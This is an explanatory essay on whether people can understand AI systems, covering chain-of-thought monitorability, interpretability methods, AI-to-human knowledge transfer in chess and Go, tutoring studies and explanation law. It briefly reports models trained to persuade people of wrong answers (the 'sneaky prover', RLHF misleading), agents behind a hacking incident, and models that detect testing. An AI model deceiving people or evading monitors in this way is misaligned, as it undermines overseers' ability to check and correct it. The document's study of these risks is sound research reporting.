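Google DeepMind has called its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though still legible, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026). The paper audits what three leading developers publish about five conditions for monitoring a model through its written reasoning. The reasoning has to exist and be necessary, be readable, and reflect the real computation. It also has to let a monitor catch harmful behaviour, and do so better than the model's actions alone would. No developer reports on all five conditions, but each condition is reported on by at least one of them.

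Developers have begun to publish measurements, as the joint paper asked, but these didn't prevent the release of Astra. OpenAI argued that the model was more likely than its predecessor to respect safety restrictions. It also said it would not let monitorability decline further beyond a certain limit, which it hasn't specified, without new ways to show that its models behave well. The decline may be reversible, since *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that models can be trained specifically to make their reasoning easier to monitor. Nobody yet knows whether the improvement lasts through further training.

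Davies and Bearman also note that one OpenAI report on misbehaving agents printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' own reasoning, presumably because readers couldn't have followed the original. Monitoring can still help. OpenAI has said that its monitor would probably have caught the agents responsible for a hacking incident at the AI company Hugging Face if it had been running.

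### What a perfect account of the model would leave out

If all this research succeeded, anyone could find out exactly why a model produced a given output. Sometimes that is all people want to know, as with the plumber who wants to know what caused her refusal. But a mathematician who asks why the zeros lie on the line wants to understand the mathematics rather than Claude. Historians can likewise discover how someone came up with an idea without being able to follow the proof that uses it.

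| What people don't understand | What a full account of the model would add | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The plumber's refused loan | The true reason for the refusal | Whether the reason is fair |
| A model that behaves well in tests | Whether it recognised the tests | How it will behave in situations nobody thought to examine |
| How proteins fold | The patterns AlphaFold found in finished shapes | The folding itself, which was not in its training data |
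| The Riemann proof | How Claude arrived at its key step | Why that step works |
| The flash crash | Each program's rule | What the rules did together when the large sale arrived |
| A law drafted by AI | What led the model to write each clause | How courts will read the clause, and whether the public wants it |

Interpretability therefore helps most when the model makes the decision that people need to understand. With it, Ana, the new driver, could learn the true reason for her speed limit of 57, and an ombudsman could find out whether an agent had used the plumber's tax return. It helps less when a model produces a separate work, such as a proof or a statute, because people can study the work directly, and the work is what they find hard to understand.

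Markets are the hardest case for interpretability research, because they may contain no opaque model to explain. The two booksellers' rules were each a single line of arithmetic. Even if researchers could fully explain an agent, including how it responds to everything its teammates might do, they would still have to work out what hundreds of such agents do together. Running the agents may be the quickest way to find out.

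Interpretability research might show that ChatGPT wrote a clause in Porto Alegre's water-meter ordinance because similar clauses were common in its training data. That would explain the clause without justifying it, and someone would still have to give a reason that the council could defend.

### Can AI do the explaining?

Optimists reply that people can leave this work to AI. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. They tested each explanation by using it to predict when the neuron would be active, and only a little over 1,000 scored well.

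Newer methods explain more. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. The first receives a list of numbers from inside the original model and describes it in words. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, as the first term of the sparse autoencoder's objective does, but a few paragraphs of English replace the list of features. From these descriptions, the second copy recovers 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the numbers. Researchers can read the descriptions directly, whereas Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the output of the company's earlier tools needed interpretation.

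Researchers have already used the method to find the cause of a fault in a model. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. That led the researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

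The descriptions also contain invented details. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description may include a king who isn't in the text. The training doesn't require the English to be true, only that the second copy can rebuild the numbers from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the general themes more reliable than the details, and they confirm important findings by other means.

AI can also explain proofs, markets and laws, as it did when Sernau and Claude wrote a documented edition of the Riemann proof, though whether such explanations teach people anything is a separate question. This gives interpretability a second, less direct use. Interpretability can't explain the proof or the market, but it might show whether the AI explaining them is reporting honestly. Shulman's objection left open how people would know whether to trust an AI interpreter, and such a check would answer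 that question.

Current interpretability methods can't yet show that a model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that if their method found no problem in a model, that would be only modest evidence of safety, because the method could easily have missed the computation that mattered. For now, people have to test an AI's explanations themselves. If the AI is explaining a proof, they can ask it to write each claim in the proof assistant Lean and have Lean's kernel check it. They can test an explanation of a bank's model by using it to predict the model's next hundred decisions. An explanation of a market crash is harder to test because the same crash won't happen again.

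## Can AI tutors and translators carry machine-made knowledge to people?

If a model has worked out something new, somebody has to teach it to people before they can use it. The best evidence that this is possible comes from chess, where programs have been stronger than any person for decades. Players study with these programs, but they usually get only a move and an evaluation, and have to work out the reason themselves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract some of these reasons from AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, and teach them to four grandmasters.

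### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many sequences of moves and picks the one it rates highest. Its network turns each position in these sequences into a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for a set of weights, one for each number, that gave the chosen sequence a higher weighted total than the rejected ones at every step. They preferred sets with mostly zero weights, to isolate a single idea. Each set represents something that AlphaZero's plan increases, such as the activity of its pieces, and the researchers don't have to name it in advance.

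They then put the candidate concepts through two tests, which fewer than 2 in 100 passed. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the finished program's move in positions involving that concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. To test for novelty, they tried to rebuild each remaining concept from patterns in AlphaZero's own games and, separately, from patterns in human games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better match, which eliminated 27 per cent of those remaining.

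The grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each first tried 12 to 16 puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, with no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
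|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper gives the last gain as 6 points, but it is 9 when calculated from the puzzle counts. Together, the four went from 25 to 47 per cent correct. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts and did worse on 2.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since it involved only four people. It also lacked a control they had used with the machine pupil, in which they trained some copies on random positions from AlphaZero's games to see how much any good example would help. No grandmaster studied random positions, so some of the gain may have come from learning to expect strange moves, as the researchers acknowledge.

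In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the same square. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still come out ahead. Without that advance, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four, and could explain part of AlphaZero's plan in another puzzle in ordinary chess terms. Yet Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles have in common, so the grandmaster had apparently begun to use a concept that nobody can yet state.

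### What Go players learned without a teacher

The evidence from the board game Go covers far more people, though nobody set out to teach them. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to rate 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found that before the first freely available superhuman program came out in 2017, a professional's average move reduced the chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's best move. Afterwards, that loss shrank by about 30 per cent. Professionals can't consult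 programs during a match, so the improvement was in their own play.

Shin and colleagues found evidence that Go players had learned something general from the programs, rather than simply memorising their moves. The 60 per cent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice also got better. So did moves 21 to 50, although by move 21 nearly every game has reached a sequence not seen in any earlier game. Players also replied better when an opponent departed from the program's recommended line.

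It is less clear whether they can say what they learned. Even top professionals don't understand all of the programs' moves, according to an MIT Technology Review article that towforce (2026) quotes on a computer-chess forum. One professional said of AI, "It seems like it's thinking in a higher dimension."

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) compared the quality of human and AI decisions before and after AlphaGo. The essayist Karlsson reports its view that Go players began to learn once a later program, Leela Zero, let them see the reasoning behind a move. Karlsson doubts this explanation. The "reasoning" consisted of the sequences the program had considered and its estimates of who would win. Players could also ask it about any position as often as they liked, and that much practice with instant feedback might explain the improvement by itself.

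The lack of explanation may matter more for weaker players. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studied the standard opening patterns that professional Go players use in the corners of the board. The most popular pattern of the AI era had almost never appeared before 2017, and soon made up 18.7 per cent of the total. The best tenth of players took up such patterns more than the weakest tenth. The researchers suggest that because AI doesn't explain why a pattern is good, only strong players can work out how to follow it up. Their earlier study found that weaker professionals gained more in overall move quality, but they also had more mistakes to eliminate. One drawback of the new knowledge was that openings became less varied, with the four most common patterns rising from at most 13 per cent of the total to 37 per cent.

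Ten years of study haven't closed the gap between people and Go programs. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, won a three-game match against KataGo (이, 2026, *'인간이 AI 이겼다' 신진서, 카타고에 역전 우승…공식 2점 접바둑 첫 2연승*). But he started each game with two extra stones, an advantage of about 17 points (羊城晚报, 2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*). He also had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. After losing the first game, he won the second by choosing an opening that settled much of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up.

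### Training a model to be understood

Neither AlphaZero nor KataGo was built to explain anything. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a language model to write solutions that a weaker checker could follow. They used school mathematics problems with known answers. A small model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, wrote the solutions. In its "helpful" role, it earned the most reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role, for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier. The researchers trained the two models in turn, so the verifier had to catch increasingly subtle errors.

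As training went on, people checking the solutions under time pressure judged the helpful prover's work more accurately, even though the training had used only a machine checker. The helpful prover got fewer problems right than a model trained only for correct answers, whose solutions people found hard to check. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". The same training also made the sneaky prover's errors harder for people to spot. The experiment measured only whether people could tell a right solution from a wrong one, which they could do without learning any mathematics they could use elsewhere.

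In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that models teach their users through conversation. In this approach, which they call agentic interpretability, a model learns what a person knows and misunderstands and adapts its explanations to fit. In their hypothetical example, a chess tutor notices that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower, positional play. It could then introduce a new concept, "super_chess_37", through puzzles just beyond what she can solve alone. Kim and colleagues admit that the approach depends on a cooperative model and may miss important behaviour in a deceptive one. It is also hard to evaluate, because the learner's replies shape the lesson and no two conversations are alike.

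An AI tutor may also lack words for what it has to teach. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues detected human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers of a strong chess network, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy in the deeper layers. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes coining new words for machine concepts, much as English speakers coined "doomscroll".

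In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added one new word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent that word, using examples of a concept such as flattery or short answers. They then asked the model what the word meant. To check the model's description, they put it into a prompt in place of the word and measured whether the model's answers still showed the concept.

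A description can pass this check and still mean nothing to people. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes a word trained to produce single-sentence answers. The model gave "lack" as a synonym, and adding "Give me a lack answer" to a question made its answers much shorter. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. The natural language autoencoders of 2026 share this weakness to some extent, because their training rewards descriptions that work for a second copy of the model rather than for a person.

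### Being convinced without learning

An explanation may persuade people even when it is wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that people became more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations when it explained them, whether or not the recommendations were correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reported a similar effect. The researchers trained models on human approval, a standard method, without instructing them to mislead, and then asked people with limited time to judge the answers. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks, and people approved more wrong answers than before.

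A simplification can also leave out something essential. A tutor might summarise AlphaZero's plan as "give up the queen for long-term pressure", which is true, but a pupil who followed it without first luring the pawn forward would lose. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries of scientific texts with the originals and found that many turned a finding about the people studied into a claim about people in general. The models they tested are now old, but a reader who sees only the summary still can't tell what is missing.

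People overestimate how well they understand even everyday objects such as zippers, so a learner's sense of having understood is a poor measure of teaching. Testing her without the AI is a better one. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024). Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more of the practice problems than students without one. In a later exam without AI, they scored 17 per cent lower than the students who had never had it, but they didn't think they had learned less. Students who used a second version of the chatbot, which gave hints designed by teachers and withheld the answers, did far better still in practice and about as well in the exam as the students who had never had AI.

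Other results are more encouraging. For *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Greg Kestin and colleagues taught 194 Harvard physics students one topic with an AI tutor and another in class. The students learned about twice as much with the tutor, judging by tests taken right after each lesson. Such experiments are still rare. A Stanford review found only 52 studies that could test cause and effect among 1,686 papers, according to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (November 2026). Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

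All these lessons covered material that people already understood, and the instructors in both experiments had given the tutor correct solutions to work from. When a mathematician tries to understand an AI proof by questioning a model, no instructor has given the model a correct solution.

### How to check a tutor who knows more than you

A person can test how easily explanations fool her even if she can't judge a particular one. Suppose she reads explanations of 100 claims, half of them true, and the AI has tried to make all of them convincing. She accepts 45 of the true claims and 40 of the false ones. Only 53 per cent of the claims she accepted are true, barely better than the 50 per cent she could expect from accepting claims at random. If she had accepted only 5 false ones, the figure would be 90 per cent. This test applies the idea behind Kirchner's sneaky prover to a human reader.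 However, somebody has to know which of the test claims are true, and the claim she cares about may be harder to judge than any of them.

She could also have two models argue for opposite answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about stories they hadn't read. They chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after following a debate, compared with 60 per cent without one. But the debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were real. An earlier experiment by Alicia Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from debate for readers with limited time. With an unfamiliar theory, the debaters may have no text to quote that a lay judge would understand.

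Kim and colleagues suggest questioning a model while researchers alter its internal workings. A model lying about itself would have to keep its answers consistent with changes the researchers could see. This method would be a better test of a model's claims about itself than of its claims about chess or physics.

The most direct check is to test what learners can do. Researchers could give one group the real explanation and another a plausible decoy, then set both groups new problems to solve without help. The learners would have to be people, since a machine might do well with an instruction like "lack" that might not help a person. Researchers should also score the answers against real outcomes rather than the tutor's own answers. In the chess study, AlphaZero supplied both the lessons and the answer key, but the grandmasters could also have played on from each position against a strong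 opponent to see who won. A forecaster could apply a new idea about hurricanes to next season's storms. But a finance minister who receives an AI's explanation of why a tax reform will raise wages may wait ten years for a result, and even then economists will disagree about what caused it.

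## What do laws and institutions require, and could they require more?

Companies have little reason to give a true explanation that might embarrass them, so people who want one often depend on the law. Most existing legal duties concern a single decision about one person, though a few are meant to make a whole system understandable to the people who use or oversee it.

### One decision at a time

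A mobile phone company in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in court papers as CK. It relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, which had rated her not creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached that rating, the agency told her it had given equal weight to certain data about her. It also sent her a score suggesting her credit was very good.

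CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. The Court of Justice of the EU, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), held that this gives CK "a genuine right to an explanation". The agency can't satisfy that right by sending her a complex formula or describing every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It also can't refuse because the calculation is complicated. If it claims a trade secret, it has to show the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much she may see.

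The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK to what extent different data would have changed the result. This kind of explanation would fit the case of the plumber, whose irregular income counted against her only in combination with a recent move and a pattern of card use. The bank could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with a steady income. But it could also truthfully say that she would have got it without the move, or with different card use, and it could choose which of these to mention. She also wouldn't learn why the model treats the combination as risky, so she would struggle to argue that it shouldn't.

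The right doesn't cover decisions in which a person plays a real part. Courts read this limit narrowly. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. But legislators may loosen the rules. The GDPR now bans solely automated decisions of this kind except in listed cases, such as when the person consents. The European Commission wants to move away from that ban, according to AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early draft by national governments appeared to drop the change. The governments agreed on a joint position in October, but White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

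Article 86 of the EU AI Act goes further than the GDPR in one respect, because it also covers decisions that people make with the help of AI. It gives anyone seriously affected a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (Springlex, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, 2024). It applies only to certain systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used for credit scoring. It exempts AI used as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. If Ana's personal speed limit counted as traffic safety, she couldn't use Article 86 to ask why it fell to 57.

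In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders since the 1970s to give rejected applicants specific reasons. In 2022 the federal consumer finance regulator said that lenders must do so even if their models are too complex for them to understand. But the official commentary on the rule advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and lenders can list a factor such as "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. An applicant might therefore receive a list of three factors without learning that they mattered only in combination.

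### Whole systems

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that a deployer, such as a bank, can interpret its output, and to supply instructions. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system, which includes knowing its relevant capacities and limits, not relying on it too much, and being able to override or stop it. A loan officer who can predict the model's mistakes without understanding why it makes them could probably meet that standard.

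The EU postponed these duties in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The AI Act dates below come from the amending regulation on EUR-Lex and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

| Duty | What people can find out | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | How a computer reached a decision about them | Since 2018 |
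| AI Act, Article 50 | That they are dealing with an AI system | Since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role in a decision about them | Formally since 2 August 2026, but probably of no use before 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | How to interpret, override and stop a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices |

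Article 86 has not been postponed, but the rules that decide which systems are high-risk have, so people may have no system to invoke it against until those rules apply. Many systems will be exempt for longer, because a high-risk system already in use when the rules begin is covered only once its design changes significantly. The bank could install its loan model in November 2027 and apparently have none of these duties unless it significantly changed the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

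Some governments also publish registers of the algorithms they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened theirs in 2020, and Britain made entries compulsory for central government departments in 2024. An entry typically describes what a tool is for, what data it uses and what part people play. Registers help because people can't ask for an explanation of a system they don't know exists. But a parliamentary committee found that British departments had published only 33 entries by January 2025. Entries also describe each tool separately, so someone whose benefit claim passes through four tools can read all four entries without learning how the tools affect one another.

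### AI agents and the Manchester Compact

No binding rules have been written specifically to make AI agents understandable, but experts have begun to agree on what such rules might contain. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents lists ten principles, including legibility, which means that deployers, users and affected outsiders can follow how an agent planned, which tools it chose and how it reasoned. A separate principle, auditability, requires only that somebody can reconstruct what the agent did.

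Under the legibility principle, developers should build displays that combine a summary of the agent's plan, a record of its tool use, and signs of whether it followed the rules. Deployers should decide which consequential actions the agent flags to users as they happen, since nobody can watch every step. Where several agents share a task, the industry should agree on conventions for how they explain themselves to people and to one another. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real reasoning, so a developer could follow these recommendations and still display a false account.

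The most prominent international proposal is about control. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He warned that AI might soon improve itself in ways people can't fully understand. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" there. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would have four parts:

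- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these requires anyone to understand why a system works, though people who don't may struggle to tell when it is going wrong. Even control may be hard to guarantee. Britain's AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

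### What the duties leave out

The two Amazon booksellers could have complied with almost all of these rules. Each could have explained any price in one sentence and described its program accurately in a register, and the book's price would still have reached $23 million. Laws impose duties on somebody who can carry them out, such as a lender or a manufacturer, and neither bookseller was responsible for the interaction. Bengio and colleagues write that failures spreading among agents will need measures "that no single party can implement alone". They also say that following all ten principles wouldn't rule out harm that spreads through society to people who have nothing to do with an agent.

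Financial regulators have gone furthest towards covering interactions. After the flash crash, the US Securities and Exchange Commission required the industry to build a single record of orders in the country's share and options markets. However, the record leaves out futures, including the E-mini contracts in which the crash began. The EU requires very large online platforms to assess the risks they pose to society, but each platform assesses only itself.

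Even fewer rules cover machine-made knowledge. A company that relies on an AI-written proof has no general duty to find someone who understands it. The closest thing to such a duty is a private rule that the Clay Institute pays a prize for a proof only after mathematicians have accepted it.

### Stronger duties

Governments could require agents to exchange messages that people can read, but this would make the agents slower. In *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), Tianyu Fu and colleagues let language models pass internal numbers to one another instead of writing text, and the models worked about twice as fast and slightly more accurately. A company whose agents used English could therefore lose business to one whose agents didn't, especially since outsiders rarely see messages between agents inside a company. Agents could also follow the rule without being understood. "Handle this as usual" is plain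 English, but people reading it may not know what the agents usually do. An inspector could test for this by asking an outsider to predict the agents' next actions from their messages.

Another proposal is to require critical services to keep enough staff who can run them without AI. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and the electricity companies restored it within hours by sending staff to work the switches by hand. Maintaining such skills takes wages and practice time every year, and a company may never need them. Banks would be tempted to cut the expense when their rivals did. Regulated electricity and water monopolies can usually pass it on to customers, so the duty would be easier to sustain there. A company could meet the requirement on paper by writing instructions and holding a drill announced a month ahead, so regulators would need to hold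 some drills without warning. Even staff who can take over may not understand what the AI was doing, and some services could run by hand only at a reduced level.

Paying people to explain machine-made results would be cheaper. At $200,000 a year, the 15 years of specialist work needed for OpenAI's October results would cost $3 million. The harder problem is finding specialists who can follow the results and persuading them to spend time explaining them when universities mostly reward new discoveries. One government or foundation could start alone, since this wouldn't put its country's companies at a disadvantage. But if it pays for finished texts, it may get AI-written ones that nobody learned anything from. It could instead pay people once they can present a result and answer questions about it without AI.

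The most demanding proposal is to allow only systems that independent experts can explain. If such a rule applied to everything, it would have kept aspirin off the market until 1971, when researchers discovered how it works, and it would now deprive forecasters of their best hurricane model. Countries that adopted the rule would also worry about falling behind those that didn't. Developers could look for experts willing to accept a plausible story, so the rule would have to define an explanation by what it lets experts do, such as predict the system's behaviour in new cases.

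Cynthia Rudin has suggested a narrower version for high-stakes decisions that would forbid an unreadable model only where a readable one performs equally well. She also proposed a milder rule requiring organisations that use unreadable models to publish how accurate a readable one would be. This would be a small burden on the bank and would give the plumber evidence to use in a dispute. The bank could cheat by building a deliberately poor readable model, but a regulator could prevent this by letting outsiders try to build a better one from the same data.

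### When explaining makes the answer worse

An obligation to explain can reduce accuracy. OpenAI's researchers found this when they trained a model to write solutions that a weaker checker could follow, and it can happen to people too. In a 1991 experiment by Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler, students tasted and rated five strawberry jams. The ratings of students who simply tasted the jams agreed fairly well with expert rankings (a correlation of 0.55), but the ratings of those who first had to analyse their reasons barely agreed with them (0.11). The second group had apparently settled on reasons that were easy to put into words and adjusted their ratings to match. Trained experts may be less vulnerable. In a later study by Joseph Melcher and Schooler, describing a wine made untrained drinkers worse at recognising it, but not trained drinkers, who had better words for what they tasted.

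People who have to justify themselves may also choose whatever is easiest to defend. A nurse who senses that something is wrong with a patient might say nothing if all the tests are normal and she knows she will have to give a reason. But in a 1999 review of the research, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability can also improve judgement. It helps most when people know before they decide that they will have to explain their reasoning to somebody whose views they don't know. If they have already committed themselves to a decision, they tend to defend it. This is an argument for requiring a bank to show how its model makes decisions before the bank starts using it, as well as after somebody complains.

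How much accuracy is worth giving up depends on what people would do with the explanation. The plumber could use an explanation to contest the refusal, which may justify a slightly less accurate model. People in the path of a hurricane mainly need the best available forecast. Legislators could try to avoid the trade-off by leaving the model as it is and requiring a separate explanation of each decision, as the GDPR in effect does. That doesn't reduce accuracy, but the explanation may not match the decision, as CK found.

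## Is this a real loss, or the ordinary division of intellectual labour?

Requiring explanations takes time and money and sometimes reduces accuracy, so it makes sense only if people lose something when they stop understanding the systems they depend on. Perhaps they lose very little. Airline passengers understand almost nothing about how an aircraft works, and nobody thinks them foolish for flying. If AI ran a region's electricity grid, residents might simply be trusting one more expert.

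### The case that nothing new is happening

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argues that it is often rational to believe something only because one trusts others who have the reasons. He believes relativity is correct, but he struggled with first-year calculus and suspects he could never follow the evidence. He has good reasons to think that physicists have good reasons for believing it, and he thinks that is enough. If he insisted on judging everything for himself, his beliefs would be cruder and less reliable.

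Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. The team searched more than two million pictures for a particular kind of event and found 47. Just collecting the data took about 50 person-years. None of the authors could have done the experiment alone, and many wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence, or only the group knows it.

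In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek treats this kind of ignorance as an achievement. He quotes the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who wrote that civilization advances when people can do more of the important things "without thinking about them". A shopkeeper adding up a bill carries digits from one column to the next without asking why that works, which frees her to think about something else.

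In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce, either because somebody has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has gone. The price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without knowing why. Hayek compares them to an engineer who watches a few dials. The economy draws on knowledge that no single person has. Hayek adds that people stumbled on the price system without understanding it and kept it because it worked. The price system is therefore a closer precedent for AI than an aircraft is, since engineers designed the aircraft.

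On this view, a resident of a region with an AI-run grid is in the same position as the passenger. Neither can follow why the system does what it does, but both have good grounds to think it works and would be worse off if they refused to use it until they understood it. Few residents understand the present grid either, so AI would change only whom they trust.

### Who holds the reasons?

Hardwig allows one person to trust a second, who trusts a third, but the chain must end with "someone who possesses the necessary evidence". The passenger's chain usually does. She trusts the airline, the airline trusts the aviation authority and the manufacturer, and somewhere an engineer can explain why the wing will hold. If the AI running the grid disconnects a power line, the operators know that such decisions have kept the lights on for years, but nobody may be able to explain why the AI made this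 one.

Hayek's example doesn't cover this case because, in his economy, somebody understands each part even though nobody understands the whole. A few people know why tin is scarce, and he wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot" because that person knows the local circumstances. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) makes the same distinction in science. It accepts dependence on a human expert because a member of the community still understands the matter and other people can question her. They have no such expert to question if no human understands an AI system's output.

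They also report the philosopher Ortmann's opposing view that relying on AI requires only established reliability. This is how people treat instruments. A doctor accepts a thermometer reading as good evidence of a fever, without needing an explanation for it, because people have checked thermometers against known temperatures. If the grid's AI is an instrument, the operators' chain of trust ends with the people who tested it, who have evidence of its reliability.

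As far as knowledge is concerned, relying on an AI system seems like the ordinary division of intellectual labour. When a system disconnects a power line, its operators may well know that the decision was right, but they still don't understand why. How much that matters depends partly on whether they can trust the system and repair it, and on what they owe to the people it affects.

### Does the expert share your interests?

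Hardwig allows a layperson to reject an expert's word if the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering up for colleagues. He thinks such suspicions matter less among experts, because they can test one another's arguments and will catch a dishonest colleague. The layperson can't test the arguments, so she relies on experts to police one another.

Aviation shows both the weakness and the strength of that arrangement. Boeing employees deceived the regulator about the 737 MAX, but other engineers could work out what its flight-control function, MCAS, had done. Pilots also have a reason to want a safe landing because they are on the plane, whereas an AI system doesn't share the risk. It may have learned a goal in training that its developers never intended, or it may serve an owner who cares more about costs than about blackouts. If nobody can follow its reasoning, outside engineers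 can test only its behaviour, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

Heidari and Mohseni argue that even an AI system more accurate than any human expert might not pursue human ends. Confirming that it does requires a check that doesn't rely entirely on AI, and they think such a check requires human understanding for now. They concede that this argument would carry less weight if researchers learned how to give AI the right aims and could prove they had done so. The argument therefore applies to the present situation, which could last a long time.

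Hardwig's experts aren't guaranteed to be trustworthy either, but people have long experience of human motives and ways to punish those who act on bad ones. A dishonest engineer can lose her licence and her reputation. Heidari and Mohseni point out that current AI systems have no licence or reputation to lose, although their developers do.

### Who would notice, and who could fix it?

Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never says why. It could supply a vaccine against a new virus, and they think people should use it. But nobody could explain why the vaccine works, or carry on the research if the oracle were gone.

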